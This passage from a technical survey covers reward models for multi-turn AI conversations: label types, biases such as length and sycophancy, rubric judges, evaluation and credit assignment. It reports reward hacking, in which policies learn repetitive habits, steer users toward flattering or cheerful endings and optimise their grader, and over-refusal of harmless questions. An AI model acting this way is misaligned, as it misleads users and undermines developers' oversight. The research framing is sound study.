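L = −log σ(r(C⁺ | x₁) − r(C⁻ | x₁))

The prefix models matched human preferences better, while the chain models often missed finer distinctions. Shani and colleagues' policies, by contrast, did better when they learned from comparisons of whole conversations. Both results can hold because the studies measured different things. Chen, Hong and colleagues measured how well a model predicts labels, and a choice between two replies to the same message is easier to predict than a choice between two long conversations. Shani and colleagues measured the trained policies, and labels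 that are harder to predict can still be better to train on.

Another result from InterMT favours whole-conversation labels. Models trained on one kind of label could partly predict the other, and predicting turn labels from whole-conversation labels consistently worked better than the reverse. The researchers think this is because overall preferences are more stable, while preferences about a turn depend on the moment. The order of annotation may also have contributed, since people rated the conversation right after rating its turns and probably carried some of those ratings over.

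The researchers also varied the number of turns in the training data, keeping the amount of data and compute equal. Models trained on more of the early turns predicted preferences about later turns more accurately, but the benefit shrank as the conversations got longer. They attribute this partly to early turns losing relevance. Short training conversations therefore help score somewhat longer ones but are a weak basis for scoring very long ones.

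InterMT also suggests caution about replacing the annotators with language models. The models' scores agreed with people's about 60% of the time for single turns and markedly less often for whole conversations. When five models from 2024 and 2025 had to pick the better of two conversations, they agreed with people between 51% and 55% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. They did no better at picking the better of two turns. Images probably made the task harder than it is for text alone.

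The effect of labelling errors depends on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose people agree about a type of pair, and the labelling model matches their choice 60% of the time and its errors are random. The best-fitting score difference is then log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, which is small but has the right sign. If the errors are systematic, the reward model learns their pattern as if it were a preference.

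### What else the model learns

Length is the best-known accidental preference. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to almost three times that length. An older model picked the correct answer at about chance level when the lengths were similar, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. In a separate test, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The scores also varied with how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models.

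Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length and expressed uncertainty by finding the direction for each bias in the reward model's internal vectors and removing it. This worked less well for sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and for model style.

A whole conversation gives a reward model more features to pick up than a single reply does, including the number of turns and the user's own messages. Users often say thanks after getting good help, so a reward model can lower its loss by giving a higher score to any conversation with a cheerful ending. The policy doesn't write the user's last message, but it can steer the conversation towards a cheerful one. Meta has trained a model to predict whether users will react to a reply with a heart, which makes the user's pleasure the target.

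Labels from human experts don't prevent these problems. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used a Bradley-Terry model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between counselling replies. A policy trained on its scores began about 60% of its replies with "Okay", up from almost none, and often stacked several questions into one. The researchers point out that neither habit is a fault in a single reply. The habits become faults through repetition, which a rater comparing two replies to the same message has little chance to notice.

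To stop the reward model from rewarding these habits, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred reply had none of the listed habits and the rejected reply had at least one. Accuracy on held-out preferences barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When a policy was trained with the new model, its scores still rose while its quality fell, mostly through different habits.

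A reward model inherits some of its preferences from the pretrained model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma. These differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models with the source and amount of preference data held constant. The choice of Gemma-2-9B as the starting point in MUSIC therefore also affects the reward model's values, though probably not by design.

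### When a rubric replaces the trained model

An LLM judge with a rubric needs few or no preference pairs, so developers tend to use one when they can describe what they want but lack labelled conversations. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSess*, built one for role-playing chatbots, which have to stay in character over many turns. The judge reads a whole session and lists which written criteria apply, such as a repetitive loop or a gradual drift out of character. A formula then computes the score for each of four qualities:

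score = baseline + sum of the weights of the criteria that apply

with a cap at both ends. The researchers set the baselines and weights using a small number of sessions that people had rated, so the scoring is partly learned. They then had three annotators hold 50-turn conversations with five chatbots playing eight characters, and checked how often the judge ranked two chatbots in the same order as the annotators.

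| Share of pairs ranked as people ranked them | Interactive ability | Human-likeness | Role consistency | Contextual coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Without the rubric | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Scoring turn by turn | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The 0.20 is well below the 0.50 expected from guessing, probably because a chatbot that ends every reply with a question looks engaging in each turn but mechanical over a session. Five chatbots are a small sample, but the drop is large. The rubric affected the ranking less than reading the whole session did, and mainly brought the size of the scores closer to people's.

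Besides saving labels, a rubric lets developers see why a conversation got its score and change a criterion without collecting new data. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used this to correct for biased labels. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, had a language model score responses on 89 of them, and fitted weights so that the weighted sum predicted another set of AI preferences. The researchers could see that the fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, so they replaced that reward with a penalty. Models trained on the corrected reward became much less sensitive to the user's stated opinion. In a test with deliberately gender-biased labels, ordinary reward models largely copied the bias, while the rubric-based reward passed on much less of it.

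The main drawback of replacing a preference model with a written rubric is that the rubric misses any quality nobody wrote down. Baldo and colleagues keep a preference model in counselling for this reason, and cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly even when they used a shared, calibrated rubric. Poor agreement is a fair reason not to rely on the rubric, but the study doesn't show that psychiatrists would agree more often about which of two replies is better.

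A judge also has biases. In *DynSess*, the judge scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 above most of the chatbots that human annotators preferred to it, which the researchers attribute to a bias toward text that resembles language model output. They also trained one policy on the judge's scores for new conversations that the policy generated, and another on a fixed set of pairs. The judge rated the first policy higher, at 4.46 versus 4.28, but people rated the two almost equally, at 3.35 and 3.37.

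Neither LLM judges nor trained scorers are clearly more accurate overall. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested both on 1,171 pairs of complete agent conversations that included tool calls. The best LLM judge chose correctly 69.96% of the time and the best trained scorer, with 70 billion parameters, 69.21%. A trained scorer with only 7 billion parameters reached 66.96%. Language models applying written criteria had produced most of the reference labels, which may have favoured the judges. On safety, however, the best judge reached 84.8% and no trained scorer exceeded 59%. Very long inputs reduced the judges' accuracy more, probably because a judge has to read both conversations at once to compare them, while a trained scorer reads them separately. The judges also often preferred an agent that made needless tool calls to one that simply answered, a bias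 comparable to length bias.

Developers can also combine the two in a *generative reward model*, a language model trained to write out an assessment before giving a verdict. The one in the *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) applies a rubric when a task has explicit criteria and otherwise compares the policy's reply with a reference reply. The Beam developers calibrated theirs on human ratings of attributes such as clarity, tone and focus. They kept collecting ratings and periodically recalibrated the judge they used alongside it, because the judge's preferences could drift from people's as the policy changed.

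## Testing a conversation reward model

A reward model has to rank conversations correctly and keep doing so after a policy has learned to raise its score. Developers can test the ranking in minutes, but testing whether it stays correct requires training runs and eventually human participants. The main tests, from weakest to strongest evidence, are accuracy on held-out pairs, choosing among sampled replies, reinforcement learning checked against an outside benchmark, prediction of what live users do, and trials with people.

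### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Developers keep some labelled pairs of conversations out of training and count how often the model scores the preferred one higher. The result measures agreement with the people or system that produced the labels, on conversations like those in the test set.

*SDiaReward* includes a benchmark of this kind for speech, called ESDR-Bench, in which each pair contains two recordings of a whole conversation. In most pairs, one recording is real speech from YouTube, acted scenes or a studio, and the other is synthesised speech with the same words. The real recording counts as better. In the remaining pairs, both recordings are synthesised, and the one with fillers and sentence fragments counts as better than the one in formal written style.

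| Accuracy (%) | Real or synthetic speech | Spoken or written style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDiaReward, 7 billion parameters | 96.6 | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| SDiaReward, 3 billion parameters | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6 | 98.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 51.1 | 98.0 | 57.9 |

The best general-purpose models recognised spoken style, which is visible in the words, but did much worse when only the sound differed.

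These labels come from a rule rather than from human preferences. Three annotators judged 20 randomly chosen pairs and agreed with the labels 76.7% of the time. This small sample suggests that the larger model matches the labels more closely than people do, and that part of its accuracy therefore comes from learning the rule.

That model also chose the real recording in every YouTube pair, but it could have done so by detecting background noise. It reached 91–98% on three speech engines that were absent from training, so it hadn't merely learned the quirks of one synthesiser. However, it could still have relied on a cue in the real recordings, since changing the synthesiser wouldn't remove that cue. The researchers warn that optimisation could exploit acoustic shortcuts, and they have not yet trained a policy on the scores.

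*Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for spoken conversations in which both sides can talk at once. The model writes one analysis of the content and another of the timing, such as whether the assistant interrupted the user, then gives a score of 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise. The test therefore compares each score with a label for that conversation, rather than asking the model to choose between two conversations. The training data were mostly synthetic, but 389 real conversations were added in the final stage, which used reinforcement learning to improve the reward model itself.

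| Accuracy (%) after | Synthetic conversations | Real, between people | Real, person and machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 76.6 | 84.9 | 72.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on synthetic data only | 97.5 | 83.0 | 56.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on synthetic and real data | 98.5 | 86.8 | 77.3 |

Reinforcement learning on synthetic data alone raised accuracy on the synthetic test by 21 points but lowered it on real conversations with machines by 16 points. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 44 such conversations, so the drop would be seven conversations. Still, a developer who had only the synthetic test would have seen a large improvement. Chen, Ji and colleagues did not have the resources to train a dialogue system with the finished model.

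### Why accuracy does not show robustness

Held-out test pairs usually come from the same sources as the training pairs, but reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of conversation that are rare in the test set.

Suppose one rollout in a thousand ends with the assistant congratulating the user on a wonderful decision, and the reward model scores these conversations one point too high. Only about one test pair in 500 contains such a conversation, so the error can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Now let a policy maximise the score minus a KL penalty of strength β. If the policy could control the whole conversation C, the best one would give it the probability

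π(C) ∝ π₀(C) × exp(R(C)/β)

where π₀ is the original policy and R the score. If all other conversations score the same and β is 1, congratulations rise from 0.1% of conversations to about 0.3%. At β = 0.1, they rise to about 96%. The reward model and its held-out accuracy are identical in both cases.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this problem using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the training pairs for smaller reward models, then scored the responses produced by optimising against them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true score improves for a while and then often falls. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

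*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured the benefit of more data by varying the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that optimisation could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain in gold reward were exactly proportional to this square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992, and also implies slow growth.

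Fresh labels help in a different way, because they can cover the text the policy now produces. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, although the gains shrink with each round. Held-out accuracy doesn't always reflect the effect of retraining, as with Baldo and colleagues' counselling reward model.

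### Choosing among sampled replies

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested MUSIC with best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N candidate replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This tests whether the top-scoring reply is good, which matters more for training than whether the model ranks two mediocre replies correctly. Selecting for high scores also puts some optimization pressure on the reward model without changing the policy.

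Selecting from only a few candidates puts little pressure on the reward model. If one reply in a thousand has a feature that the model overrates, a set of eight replies has a 0.8% chance of containing one, while a set of 8,192, the largest in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, almost always does. The candidates also share a history, as in the MUSIC test, so the ranking of whole conversations remains untested.

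*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that resembles this use. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time, instead of 50% with two responses. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with results from best-of-N selection.

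The benchmark was also a helpful guide for reinforcement learning with PPO, but even a high-scoring reward model could produce a much worse policy if the two did not come from the same base model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of different quality.

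### Reinforcement learning with an outside benchmark

A more direct test is to train a policy on the reward model and evaluate it with a measure that was not used in training. One easy measure is a second reward model. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies that gave heavy weight to harmlessness refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but the second one penalised them. The method works only if the two models have different faults, which is less likely if they were trained on similar data.

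A better benchmark score may also have little to do with conversational ability, because a policy that writes better replies in general will also write better ones late in a conversation. *TurnWise* separates conversational ability from general reply quality by giving a model the same request twice, once by itself and once at the end of a conversation with up to eight user turns. The request makes sense without the earlier turns, and GPT-4 writes the earlier replies for every model. An LLM judge then compares the model's answer in the conversation with GPT-4's answer to the request alone, and with the model's own answer to the request alone. In the second comparison, a win rate below 50% means that the model does worse in conversation.

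| Win rate (%) | In conversation, against GPT-4 | Single prompt, against GPT-4 | In conversation, against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.5 | 88.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 48.9 | 49.7 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7 | 16.3 | 40.2 |

GPT-5 Chat is far stronger than Llama 3.1 8B, yet both have the same win rate against their own single-turn answers. Supervised training on 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations raised this win rate from 30.1 to 42.9 for a version of Olmo 3, an open model. Its score on single prompts rose only from 23.9 to 25.1, so general improvement explains little of the gain. The single-prompt score must be checked because the win rate can also rise if a model's single-turn answers get worse.

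The design doesn't test much of what a conversation reward model is for. Every request is self-contained, so a model gets no credit for asking about a missing budget. The test also can't show how a model's own replies affect later turns, because GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies.

### Simulated users as part of the instrument

If the policy is trained on conversations that include its own earlier replies, the choice of user simulator can affect the result as much as the choice of judge. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, that differed only in the simulator they talked to. Some simulators were language models instructed to role-play a user. Another was one of these models, with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat.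 Conversations had up to five turns, and the reward for each conversation was the average score from two LLM judges, which were also given the user's goal.

The researchers then tested each assistant with simulators they had not used to train it. They trained the second fine-tuned simulator on later conversations and did not use it to train any assistant. The judges' scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

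| Assistant trained with | Tested with role-playing user | Tested with fine-tuned user | Tested with second fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-playing user with personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

All three training methods look equally good when tested with the role-playing user, the usual choice in such work. With either fine-tuned user, the assistant trained in the simplest role-playing set-up scores about ten points below the best one. In a separate comparison with a role-playing simulator that started from real opening messages, the gap widened as conversations got longer.

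Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply. Three judges that had no part in training compared the replies. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user simulator won 55.4% of comparisons against the original assistant, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4%. WildBench and the fine-tuned simulator's training data both come from WildChat, so this test may favour that simulator.

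### Prediction of live user behaviour

Recorded behaviour can be used for tests that don't depend on a judge's taste. A simulator can be tested on how well it predicts a real user's next message. In Suh and colleagues' study, larger fine-tuned simulators made better predictions and also produced better assistants when used for training. The trained assistant's win rate over the original was 67.9% with a 7-billion-parameter simulator and 75.0% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Making the role-playing simulators larger brought no significant gain, probably because a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a user.

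Developers can test a reward model by comparing its scores with what users do in a live product, such as reacting to a reply, returning the next day or abandoning a task. Meta, for example, found a correlation of 0.95 between its heart-prediction model and the results of live tests. A high correlation shows that the score tracks the chosen behaviour across the versions tested, but the correlation may not hold for a policy later trained on the score, for the reasons given above. The behaviour may also be a poor guide to the user's interests, since people can react warmly to flattery and return to a chatbot that wastes their time.

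### Trials with people

In a trial, people talk to the trained policy or read its conversations without knowing which system produced them. Suh and colleagues followed the protocol of CollabLLM's user study and recruited 283 participants to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. Participants chose the better reply at each turn, for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from the reply they chose.

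| Comparison | Win rate of the first (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing user, against original | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against original | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against role-playing user | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

Training with the role-playing user raised the judges' score by 20 points in conversations with that same simulator, but participants had no detectable preference for the resulting assistant. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a modest but real gain. The study covered only writing tasks and asked people which reply they preferred. They may not have preferred the assistant that led to the better text.

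Expert judgement matters more where users can't tell whether they got good help. Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *ResidencyRL*, trained a medical agent from Gemini 3.5 Flash in consultations with simulated patients, with up to 60 dialogue turns and eight tool calls. Some of these patients concealed symptoms or resisted advice. The reward was designed, not learned from preferences. Separate calls to an LLM judge scored six parts of each consultation using written criteria and the correct diagnosis:

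| Part | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 3/9 | Urgency, tests, treatment, follow-up, safety |
| Diagnosis | 2/9 | Accuracy and ranking of possible conditions |
| History-taking | 1/9 | Symptoms, medication, habits, exposures |
| Communication | 1/9 | Rapport, gathering information, response to emotions |
| Documentation | 1/9 | Accuracy, completeness and organisation of the notes |
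| Style | 1/9 | Natural questions, no repetition, a proper ending |

The weighted sum ranged from 0 to 3, and penalties of up to 3 points were subtracted from it. Recommending a harmful treatment lost the agent 3 points, enough to cancel the score for a perfect consultation, and inventing medical history lost it 2. The reward also included a length penalty, rising from 0.1 at 30 turns to 1.0 at 40, because without it the agent went through long lists of symptoms instead of following up likely causes.

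With adversarial patients, the share of consultations with a good diagnosis rose from 81.0% to 88.0%. However, the same grader supplied both the training reward and these scores, and Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that the gain mainly shows that the agent learned to optimise its training signal. On AgentClinic, an outside benchmark, diagnostic accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on one set of cases and from 53.5% to 60.0% on another, but neither gain was statistically significant.

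Stronger evidence came from clinicians, who compared the trained agent with the original model, without knowing which was which, on 97 cases that other clinicians had helped to write. They preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of cases and the original in 10.3%. The trained agent's biggest advantage was in gathering information, and factual accuracy did not differ significantly. The patients were still simulated, so the trial shows that clinicians approve of how the agent conducts a consultation, but not whether real patients would recover sooner.

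The clinicians' choices also provided a check on an automatic grader similar to the one used in training. Where clinicians preferred the trained agent, the grader typically scored it 0.61 points above the original on a five-point scale. In the 12 cases where they did not, the grader still scored the trained agent 0.31 points higher. The grader could therefore help distinguish larger improvements from smaller ones, but a higher score did not reliably mean that a clinician would see any improvement.

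## Dividing a conversation's score among its replies

Even a perfectly accurate conversation reward model gives only one number per conversation, and training has to turn that number into an update for every reply. Write R for the score of a finished conversation with T replies, and Aₜ for the advantage of reply t. The basic update is

change in the policy ∝ Σₜ Aₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction of change that makes reply aₜ more probable after history sₜ. The formula doesn't say where the T advantages come from. A developer can give every reply the same one, simulate what would follow each reply, train a model to predict the outcome, or score each turn separately.

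### The same advantage for every reply

The simplest rule gives every reply in a conversation the same advantage, which *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) writes as A₁ = A₂ = … = A_T. GRPO uses its group-relative advantage for every reply. REINFORCE, an older algorithm, uses the conversation's score R itself, and its variant RLOO subtracts the average score of the other rollouts in the group from R. None of these needs an extra model or extra conversations.

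Suppose GRPO trains the trip planner on four rollouts:

| Rollout (invented) | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Score | Advantage of each reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asks about the budget | Recommends a closed museum | Good itinerary | 9 | +1.34 |
| B | Plans at once | Corrects the plan | Good itinerary | 7 | +0.45 |
| C | Plans at once | Corrects the plan | Itinerary over budget | 5 | −0.45 |
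| D | Asks about the budget | Suggests a suitable hotel | Itinerary for the wrong dates | 3 | −1.34 |

The closed museum is reinforced as much as the good itinerary because both are in the best conversation. Asking about the budget gets +1.34 in rollout A and −1.34 in rollout D, so the policy learns nothing about it from this group. In rollout D, a correct early action is penalized because of a later failure. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* identifies this kind of error as one of two main obstacles to training agents on long tasks.

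These errors tend to cancel over many conversations, since recommending closed museums lowers scores on average. But if the mistake lowers the score by half a point and scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 2, the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 128 conversations with the mistake and 128 without it. A GRPO group often has only four or eight rollouts.

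Zeng and colleagues measured the effect in a two-step task where an agent could search Wikipedia once before answering a question. Agents trained with one advantage for the whole run failed to use the search tool and gave exactly the right answer 20–30% of the time. When the search step had its own advantage, based partly on whether the answer appeared in the search results, the agent always ran the search correctly and gave exactly the right answer 50% of the time. A program could check the search step, which is rarely possible for a reply to a person.

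### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Another way to find out what a reply contributed is to continue the conversation from it several times. Wu and colleagues do this in CollabLLM. Their *multiturn-aware reward* for a reply is the expected score of the conversation that follows from it:

MR(aₜ | sₜ, g) = E[ R\*(sₜ, aₜ, future turns | g) ]

Here g is the user's goal, which the simulated user knows and the policy doesn't. The expectation is over the futures that the policy and the simulated user might produce together. The conversation score R\* is a designed reward with three parts:

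R\* = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judge's rating

Task success compares the final document, program or answer with a reference, and the judge mainly rates how engaging the interaction is. The cap keeps the token penalty from outweighing these two parts in long conversations. Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.0005 for coding and maths, so the penalty reaches the cap at 2,000 tokens and further text adds no penalty. They set λ to 0.0001 for documents, which vary more in length, so the penalty reaches the cap at 10,000 tokens.

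To estimate the expectation, the training software samples three continuations of each reply and averages their scores. It stops each continuation after a fixed number of further turns, w. At w = 2, scoring one reply takes up to six more replies, six simulated user messages and three ratings.

An average of three continuations is also noisy. If each continuation has a 50% chance of success, the standard error of the average is about 0.29. On coding tasks, the replies that Wu and colleagues marked as better in their training data scored 0.29 higher on average than those they marked as worse. They chose the better replies by this same score, so part of the gap is probably luck.

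They compared w = 1, 2 and 3 with three rewards based only on the current reply: a judge's rating of its helpfulness, task success alone, and the full mixture, which amounts to w = 0. On document editing, looking further ahead generally gave better documents and more efficient conversations. They chose w = 2 to balance these gains against the extra computation.

One coding conversation shows why looking ahead helps. The user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also removes common words, which the user didn't want, and another asks which options the user prefers. The helpfulness judge scores the code higher. Both replies get zero for task success, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. Under the full mixture, the question scores slightly higher than the code at w = 0. It scores far higher at w = 2 or 3, because the simulated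 user answers it and correct code follows.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on three tasks: editing documents, writing code and solving maths problems. They used PPO and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse replies. One comparison model was the original, prompted to ask questions and be proactive.

| Task and measure | Original | Prompted | PPO | Online DPO |
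|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 78.0 | 92.0 |
| Code: tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Code: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths: correct answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |

The largest gains are in interactivity, as rated by an LLM judge. The training reward also included an interactivity rating, so these gains mostly show that the policy learned to do what it was rewarded for. The gains in task results are better evidence, but they are smaller. On 200 maths problems, online DPO solved eight more than the prompted model, a four-point gain. Online DPO also used 8–18% fewer tokens.

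The policy trained on code also asked for clarification more often on a separate test of ambiguous and unambiguous questions. It did so in 53% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the unambiguous questions directly, down from 90%, so some of its additional requests for clarification were unnecessary.

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. Participants didn't know which assistant they had.

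| Result | Original | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the document 8–9 out of 10 or better | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rated the document 9–10 out of 10 | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. Ratings of the original model fell between turns six and nine, while ratings of the other two rose. Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. These results are good evidence that the whole method helps people write, but they don't isolate the effect of credit assignment, because no participant used a policy trained with the same reward at w = 0. Only the tests with simulated users included that comparison.

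Wu and colleagues argue that their reward measures the causal effect of a reply, while methods that learn from finished conversations only find correlations. But finished conversations could also show the effect of each reply if the same history came up often enough, because a policy picks its replies at random according to its own probabilities. In practice, the same history almost never comes up twice. Simulation solves this by starting several futures from one point, but it measures the effect on the simulated user. *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and Wang, 2025) applies the same idea to emotional support, where success depends even more on how realistically the simulated user reacts.

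### Learning to predict the outcome

A developer with many finished conversations can train a model to predict what usually follows a reply. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, uses such a prediction as the reward model for ordinary single-turn training. Jiang and colleagues set out the same reduction with a proof and further experiments. Each round has four steps:

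1. Deploy the current policy π and record complete conversations with their outcomes.
2. For every reply, compute Gₜ, the discounted return from that point on.
3. Train a model Q(sₜ, aₜ) to predict Gₜ from the history and the reply, for example by minimising the squared error.
4. Run single-turn GRPO from the recorded histories with Q as the reward, then deploy the new policy.

Suppose a negotiation has five replies and ends with a reward of 0.8. At γ = 0.9, the target is 0.8 for the last reply and about 0.52 for the first. Within one conversation, the targets differ only by the discount, so they don't distinguish good replies from bad ones. The model can tell them apart because it is trained on many conversations and learns which kinds of reply tend to come before good outcomes. After training, it can score a new reply with a single evaluation of Q, without simulating the rest of the conversation.

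The proof depends on one condition. In every state s, the new policy π′ must choose replies that are at least as good on average as the old policy's, as measured by the old policy's true Q-values:

E[Q^π(s, a)] for a from π′ ≥ E[Q^π(s, a)] for a from π

Then π′ has at least as high an expected return as π from any starting state. Suppose π′ writes only the first reply and π writes the rest. By the condition, this is no worse than using π throughout. If π′ also writes the second reply, the result is again no worse, because the condition also holds in the state after the first reply. Repeating this step replaces π entirely without lowering the expected return.

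In practice the condition holds only approximately. GRPO improves the average over the histories it samples, which can make some individual states worse, and the learned Q has errors. Jiang and colleagues therefore prove a second bound. If Q is never wrong by more than ε, and the optimiser falls short of the best choice in state s by δₛ, then

gain ≥ (1/(1 − γ)) × average of [β × KL(π′ ‖ π) − δₛ − 2ε]

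The average is over the states that the new policy visits. At γ = 0.9 the factor in front is 10, so when β = 0, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 0.2 even with perfect optimisation. Unless both errors are zero, the bound at β = 0 limits the loss but doesn't guarantee an improvement. ε also has to cover every possible reply, including unusual ones that the old policy never wrote, and GRPO will favour the replies that Q overrates. If the deployed policy nearly always answers in the same way, there is little data for estimating Q for other replies. Jiang and colleagues suggest deploying a version with deliberately varied tone and length, but correcting for the different source of data makes the method more complicated.

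They tested the method on six negotiation games against a fixed language model, with 400 new conversations in each of four rounds. The table gives the discounted return on new scenarios. The single-turn version sets γ to 0, so only the last reply before a deal gets any reward. (Some developers withhold later reward from earlier replies on purpose, to remove an incentive to influence the user.)

| Game | Before training | Single-turn, γ = 0 | Best of five other multi-turn methods | Learned Q |
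|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist price | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The comparison with γ = 0, which ignores later rewards, is the most informative about credit assignment. Including later rewards made almost no difference when haggling over a single price, but raised the return from 0.58 to 0.70 in Deal or No Deal, where each side values several items differently. It probably helps there because finding out what the other side wants is useful only later in the conversation. The trained policies did start to use what the other side had told them and to trade items of low value to themselves for more valuable ones.

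The discount also rewards speed, since closing a deal one turn earlier raises the return by 11%. The policies became faster, but the undiscounted rewards improved in all six games too, so speed doesn't explain the whole gain. Jiang and colleagues expect more difficulty with very long conversations or unpredictable users, because the returns vary more in those cases. The first policy also has to succeed sometimes, or every return is zero. Their method doesn't use a user simulator during training, but a language model played the other side in all the recorded conversations, so they haven't yet shown that Q can be learned from real users.

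### Judging how each turn changed the user

If a judge can assess the user's state after every reply, developers can measure progress directly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, do this for emotional support. Their simulated user starts at a point (x, y, z) that represents needs for three kinds of empathy: understanding the situation, sharing the feeling and encouraging action. The origin means that the user has everything they need. After each reply, an LLM judge says how far the user has moved along each axis. The distance from the origin is

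φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

and the immediate reward is the reduction in distance, rₜ = φₜ₋₁ − φₜ. If a reply moves the user from (6, 3, 2) to (4, 4, 2), the distance falls from 7 to 6 and the reward is 1. Zhang and colleagues took this form from potential-based shaping. They also tried rewarding the distance itself, which worked worse, because a poor reply to a user who already feels better then outscores a good reply to a very upset one.

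A reply can also prepare the ground for later progress, so the second signal is the discounted sum of these rewards from turn t onwards, Rₜ, with γ = 0.95. These returns depend strongly on the turn number, while the immediate rewards don't. The researchers therefore compare Rₜ only with returns at the same turn in the other rollouts, and rₜ with the immediate rewards of all turns in the group:

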